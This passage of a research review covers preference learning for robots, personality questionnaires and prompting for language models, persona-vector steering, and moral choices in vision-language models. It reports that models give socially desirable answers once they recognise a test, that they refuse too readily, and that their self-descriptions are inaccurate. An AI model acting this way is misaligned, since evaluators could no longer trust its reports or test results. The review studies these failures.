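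The players could have typed in those weights themselves if the game had allowed it. The researchers answer that real needs are too varied to program in advance, and that people and machines may represent them differently. This fairly describes many real tasks, but in this game the players were shown their priorities as percentages. The study shows that scouts can partly recover priorities that a person already has in explicit form. It does not test whether they could do so for someone who has never put those priorities into numbers and may apply them inconsistently.

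### Beyond the scout game

In the article that BIGAI reprinted, Yuan points out that the study covered only one task, whereas a household robot would need to help with many chores. Gao wanted to try the method on physical robots and to align beliefs and intentions as well as values. The paper suggests modeling how each user replies instead of using one model for everyone.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* that robots equipped with language models can now complete many tasks, and should also learn a person's preferences and apply them in later situations. They built a benchmark of everyday household activities in which the robot must respect physical constraints as well as preferences. Zheng is a co-author of the paper, but Yixin Zhu is not. Zhu's group studies planning around personal preferences in *Learning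 to Plan with Personalized Preferences*.

Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid asking people to judge every plan. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a robot can learn how to help by observing what people naturally do as they pursue their goals. Candon, in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, combines deliberate feedback with people's unprompted reactions, so that the robot has more to learn from without the user having to do more teaching. Natural behavior and unprompted reactions are easier to collect than accept-or-reject replies but harder to interpret. The level-2 rule would need particular care with them, since a person who frowns at a robot may not be trying to teach it anything.

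## Measuring and changing personality in language models

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave language models a personality questionnaire of the kind psychologists use to describe how people differ, then tried to change the models' answers. Guangyuan Jiang and Manjie Xu, who also led the word-learning test MEWL, shared first authorship, and Yixin Zhu was one of three corresponding authors. Zhu's group had already borrowed a test from psychology for RAVEN, its set of matrix puzzles. The aim of the personality work was partly practical, because people might want, for example, a chatbot to be extraverted and an emergency-service bot to be conscientious.

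### The questionnaire

The test is based on the Big Five, a psychological model that describes personality by five traits. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and reliability, and extraversion covers energy and sociability. Agreeableness covers kindness and forgiveness, and neuroticism covers anxiety and a tendency to get upset easily. Everyone falls somewhere on a scale for each trait.

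The Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) turns statements from public-domain personality tests for humans into multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model rates how accurately a statement such as "You love to help others" describes it, from A (very accurate) to E (very inaccurate). One version of the MPI has 120 questions and another has about 1,000. The model answers them one at a time.

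On most items, A scores 5 and E scores 1. Others are reversed, because agreeing with them suggests less of the trait. "You often make last-minute plans", for instance, counts against conscientiousness, so A scores 1 and E scores 5. The score for a trait d is the average over its N_d items:

Score_d = (1/N_d) × Σ f(answer to item α)

Here f turns the letter into points, and the scoring direction depends on the item. The researchers also calculate the standard deviation of the points, which measures how widely they spread around the average.

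Suppose a model answers two ordinary conscientiousness items with A and B, and two reversed ones with E and D. It scores 5, 4, 5 and 4, for an average of 4.5 and a spread of 0.5. A model that answers A every time scores 5, 5, 1 and 1, for an average of 3 and a spread of 2. The second model's answers contradict each other, because they describe it as both careful and careless. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat a low spread as the sign of a stable personality. They add in a footnote that the average must also be well away from 3, since a model that always chose the middle option would have no spread but also no evident personality.

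Some items mean something different when a machine answers them. For example, "You know the answers to many questions" counts against agreeableness, presumably because it sounds immodest from a person, but it is true of a language model.

### A claim that the figures do not support

For comparison, the researchers used 619,150 people's responses to the 120-item human test. They calculated the spread of each person's answers on each trait, then averaged those spreads across people. The table compares these averages with the results for four of the six models they tested.

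| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Alpaca 7B | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| T0++ 11B | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.69 |

Jiang and colleagues write that Alpaca and GPT-3.5 both reached human-level consistency on all five traits, but their figures support this only for Alpaca. GPT-3.5's spreads run from 1.22 to 1.76, well above the human figures. They kept both the claim and the figures when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. A typing error in one table is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because GPT-3.5's spreads on the 1,000-item version are similar, from 1.40 to 1.73.

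Picking answers at random would give a spread of about 1.4, and GPT-3.5's spread was larger than that on four of the five traits. GPT-NeoX was not trained to follow instructions, and the researchers describe it as lacking a stable personality, but its answers were more consistent than GPT-3.5's on three traits.

One possible cause is that GPT-3.5 tends to agree with statements. To check that it understood the questions, the researchers asked it to explain its answers. In all five examples they printed, it had agreed with the statement, including that it tends to be lazy and that it dislikes itself. The explanations make sense, so the model probably understood the questions, but agreeing with everything produces the contradictions that reversed items are meant to expose. GPT-3.5's average scores were close to the human ones on most traits, but this means little if the averages come from a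 mixture of fives and ones.

All these models are long out of date. Only the method and the claim that aligned models "do exhibit personalities" are still relevant.

### Writing a personality into the prompt

Personality Prompting (P²) builds a prompt in three steps. To make a model extraverted, it starts with a plain instruction to be an extraverted person. It then replaces the name of the trait with descriptive words from psychological studies, like "outgoing" and "talkative". Finally, the model expands these words into a short portrait of such a person, and the method puts this portrait before every question. To lower a trait, the method uses opposites of the descriptive words, supplied by a language model.

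Jiang and colleagues compared P² with two simpler prompts on GPT-3.5. One was the plain instruction from the first step, and the other used the three words per trait that worked best in an automatic search. The table gives the model's score on the trait each prompt was meant to raise.

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
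| None | 3.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.12 |
| Plain instruction | 4.12 | 4.96 | 4.58 | 4.46 | 2.83 |
| Searched words | 4.08 | 5.00 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 2.75 |
| P² | 4.54 | 4.92 | 4.58 | 5.00 | 3.75 |

P² made the biggest difference on neuroticism. Telling GPT-3.5 to be neurotic lowered its score, and only the portrait raised it. On conscientiousness the simpler prompts already came close to the maximum, and on extraversion the portrait did no better than the plain instruction. P² lost its lead on openness, on average, when GPT-4 reworded the prompt in five ways. The openness scores fell to between 3.67 and 4.25, with an average slightly below the plain instruction's score. The reworded prompts kept the lead on agreeableness and did better than the original on neuroticism.

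The prompts also changed traits they didn't target. The extraversion portrait raised extraversion by 0.58 points, but it also lowered neuroticism by 1.54 and raised conscientiousness and agreeableness by about 0.7 each. It seems to have produced a generally well-adjusted character as much as an outgoing one.

Describing an outgoing person to a model and then asking the model whether it is outgoing is circular. To get evidence from outside the questionnaire, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write short essays about what it would feel and do in five situations. In one, it arrives at a party full of strangers and its friend is late. They recruited 100 people online, 50 to judge essays written with P² and 50 to judge essays written with the searched words. The raters said whether each essay showed more or less of the trait than one written without a personality prompt, so guesses would be right half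 the time.

| Trait | P², raising it | P², lowering it | Searched words, raising it | Searched words, lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 77% | 90% | 63% | 53% |
| Conscientiousness | 73% | 45% | 70% | 42% |
| Extraversion | 90% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Agreeableness | 88% | 84% | 92% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 74% | 58% | 70% |

P² beat the searched words in nine of the ten comparisons, but neither method made GPT-3.5 seem less conscientious. In the essay, the model prompted to be careless is alone in an office with a strange vapour in the corridor. It looks for the source, calls the fire department, warns its colleagues and leaves the building. Perhaps its training to be helpful and safe was stronger than the prompt.

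The other results are decent evidence that P² changes how a model writes. They are weaker evidence about its behaviour in general, because each success rate is based on a single essay about a single situation. The essays are also still self-descriptions, in which the model only writes what it would do.

### Does the wording decide the score?

Jiang and colleagues say they are studying personality-like behaviour and are not claiming that models are conscious. They accept that an average score proves nothing by itself, and base their argument on the consistency of the answers, the model's explanations and the essays.

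Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, questioned the consistency of these scores. They put 300 questions to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using the MPI's template and two others from different research groups, and then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. ChatGPT scored 4.48 for openness with the MPI's template, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. Its scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons. Because a question about oneself has no correct answer, there is no way to tell which template is right.

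In the same study, when the MPI's options were listed in reverse order, ChatGPT averaged between 3.93 and 4.05 on every trait, including neuroticism, with almost no spread. ChatGPT seems to have answered "moderately accurate" to nearly every item, and the researchers apparently did not reverse the points on reverse-keyed items. If so, the study partly measured how readily ChatGPT agrees under each template, a tendency that reverse scoring is meant to cancel out. The answers clearly depend on the wording, but trait scores might depend on it less if they were calculated properly.

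Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, reversed the options on the MPI's 1,000-item set. The spread of GPT-2's openness score fell from 1.63 to 0.47. Spread alone would therefore have suggested that an erratic model had a very stable personality, just because the options were in a different order. The MPI's footnote rules this case out because the average was 2.95, but the example shows how much the MPI depends on that footnote.

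Models also seem to give the answers that people admire. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many Big Five questions a model was given at once. With 20 questions instead of one, GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to recognise a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had a similar effect even with a single question. The MPI is probably less exposed to this bias because it gives questions one at a time. But the bias could help explain why prompting GPT-3.5 to be extraverted also made it so much less neurotic.

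Greg Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues give the most thorough defence of such tests. They checked whether the scores meet the standards psychologists set for human tests, for example that scores on one test correlate with scores on related tests. Such checks need many test-takers, and Gupta and colleagues object that this study created them by having one model, PaLM, play many characters, which they compare to one person taking a test many times in different roles. The objection seems right if the aim is to learn what a model is like by default. But it is still useful to know that a questionnaire can detect the character a model has been prompted to play, and P² depends on its ability to do so.

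### Does a model do what its answers suggest?

A questionnaire could meet all these objections and still fail to predict behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 models' questionnaire scores predicted their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a card game, the models decided how much risk to take. Another tested whether they changed their answer to a moral question after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82%.

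Han and colleagues then prompted the models to be agreeable. The models described themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to users hardly more often, and the effect varied with the style of prompt. This challenges P² more directly than the criticism of questionnaires does, because it suggests that a personality prompt can change what a model writes about itself while barely changing its choices.

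The test may have been unfairly hard, because broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including several from its 2025 study. It compared the Big Five with questions about a specific task, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a game. When models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, their stated intentions and related attitudes correlated with their behaviour at about 0.40 on three of the four tasks, similar to the figure for people. The Big Five predicted essentially none of the models' behaviour.

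A model's behaviour may match its self-description only because its earlier answers are still in the conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the models' answers no longer predicted whether they gave in to users. The answers still predicted implicit bias, but in the opposite direction from what they stated, as models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Character prompts made the self-descriptions more stable across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

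Human traits may not suit descriptions of machines. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five very consistent scales. But when 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at only 0.09 on average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded.

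This result counts heavily against using consistency as the main evidence of a personality. Contreras's scales were more than consistent enough, but four of the five were almost unrelated to what people saw the models do. The individual correlations are imprecise because the study covered only 25 models. It also compares models with one another, so it does not test whether a prompt like P² can change one model's behaviour. Han and Kocielnik's team has better evidence on that question, and it is mostly discouraging.

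### Changing traits inside the model

Other researchers try to change a model's traits by means other than prompting. In 2025, Deng, Tang and colleagues presented a method that induces Big Five traits through a model's neurons. The same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues described Anthropic's persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity. To find one, the researchers take the average difference between the model's activity when it shows a trait and when it does not. Adding this difference to the activity while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Researchers can also measure how far a model has moved in that direction, which can warn them of a change in the trait without relying on the model's description of itself.

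Han and colleagues mention the tendencies to flatter users and to make things up as examples. These are much narrower than agreeableness or openness, and changes in them are easier to check in a model's output. Kocielnik and colleagues' results also support choosing narrow targets. Steering still needs a behavioural test afterwards, since a model could become less flattering in the test conversations and stay the same elsewhere.

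### Moral choices in words and pictures

Zhu's group has since moved from asking models about themselves to giving them choices. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues, with Zhu as last author, tested whether models make the same moral decisions from pictures as from text. A robot that relies on cameras would need to make the same decisions from both, but most safety training uses text.

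Their program generates dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and draws each as a scene from a simple computer game. It can vary one thing at a time, such as the number of lives at stake, whether the decision-maker benefits, or who the characters are. It produced 84,240 samples from 23 basic dilemmas. The models had to answer yes or no to each dilemma in three forms: a short text, a detailed caption that the model had written from the picture, and the picture itself with the description printed in it. If a model's answer to the caption differs from its answer to the picture, extra detail alone cannot explain the difference.

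The six models were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. When Llama was given the dilemma as text, its probability of acting rose from 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. LLaVA almost never acted when given text but almost always did when given pictures. It also became more likely to act when acting would benefit it. Gemini's choices still depended on the numbers in every format, much as it had kept solving the group's escape rooms from pictures when GPT-5.2 often failed. The larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one.

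Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures trigger something like fast human intuition and bypass safety training. Several models' decisions clearly changed, but the evidence does not fully support this explanation. The models were told to answer only yes or no, so they had little room for visible deliberation in any of the three forms. The paper's evidence of bypassed safeguards includes Gemini's "high refusal rate" for text, but that rate was only about 1%, compared with 0.5% or less for pictures.

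Misreading is another possible cause. The researchers say that every model could read the printed descriptions with over 95% accuracy, but their appendix reports an average of 92% for GPT-4o-mini, and 67% on the trolley dilemmas, with refusals counted as failures. Misreading does not explain Llama's insensitivity to numbers, since Llama read those dilemmas with 99% accuracy. The study has no condition in which the picture contains only the printed text, so it is hard to tell whether the scene distracts the models or whether they reason worse about any text presented as an image.

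The researchers also count it as a failure that pictures weakened the models' preferences between groups of people. That is reasonable where a model stops preferring a human to an animal. But in the text versions, the models also favoured women over men and less educated people over well-educated people, and losing those preferences is arguably an improvement.
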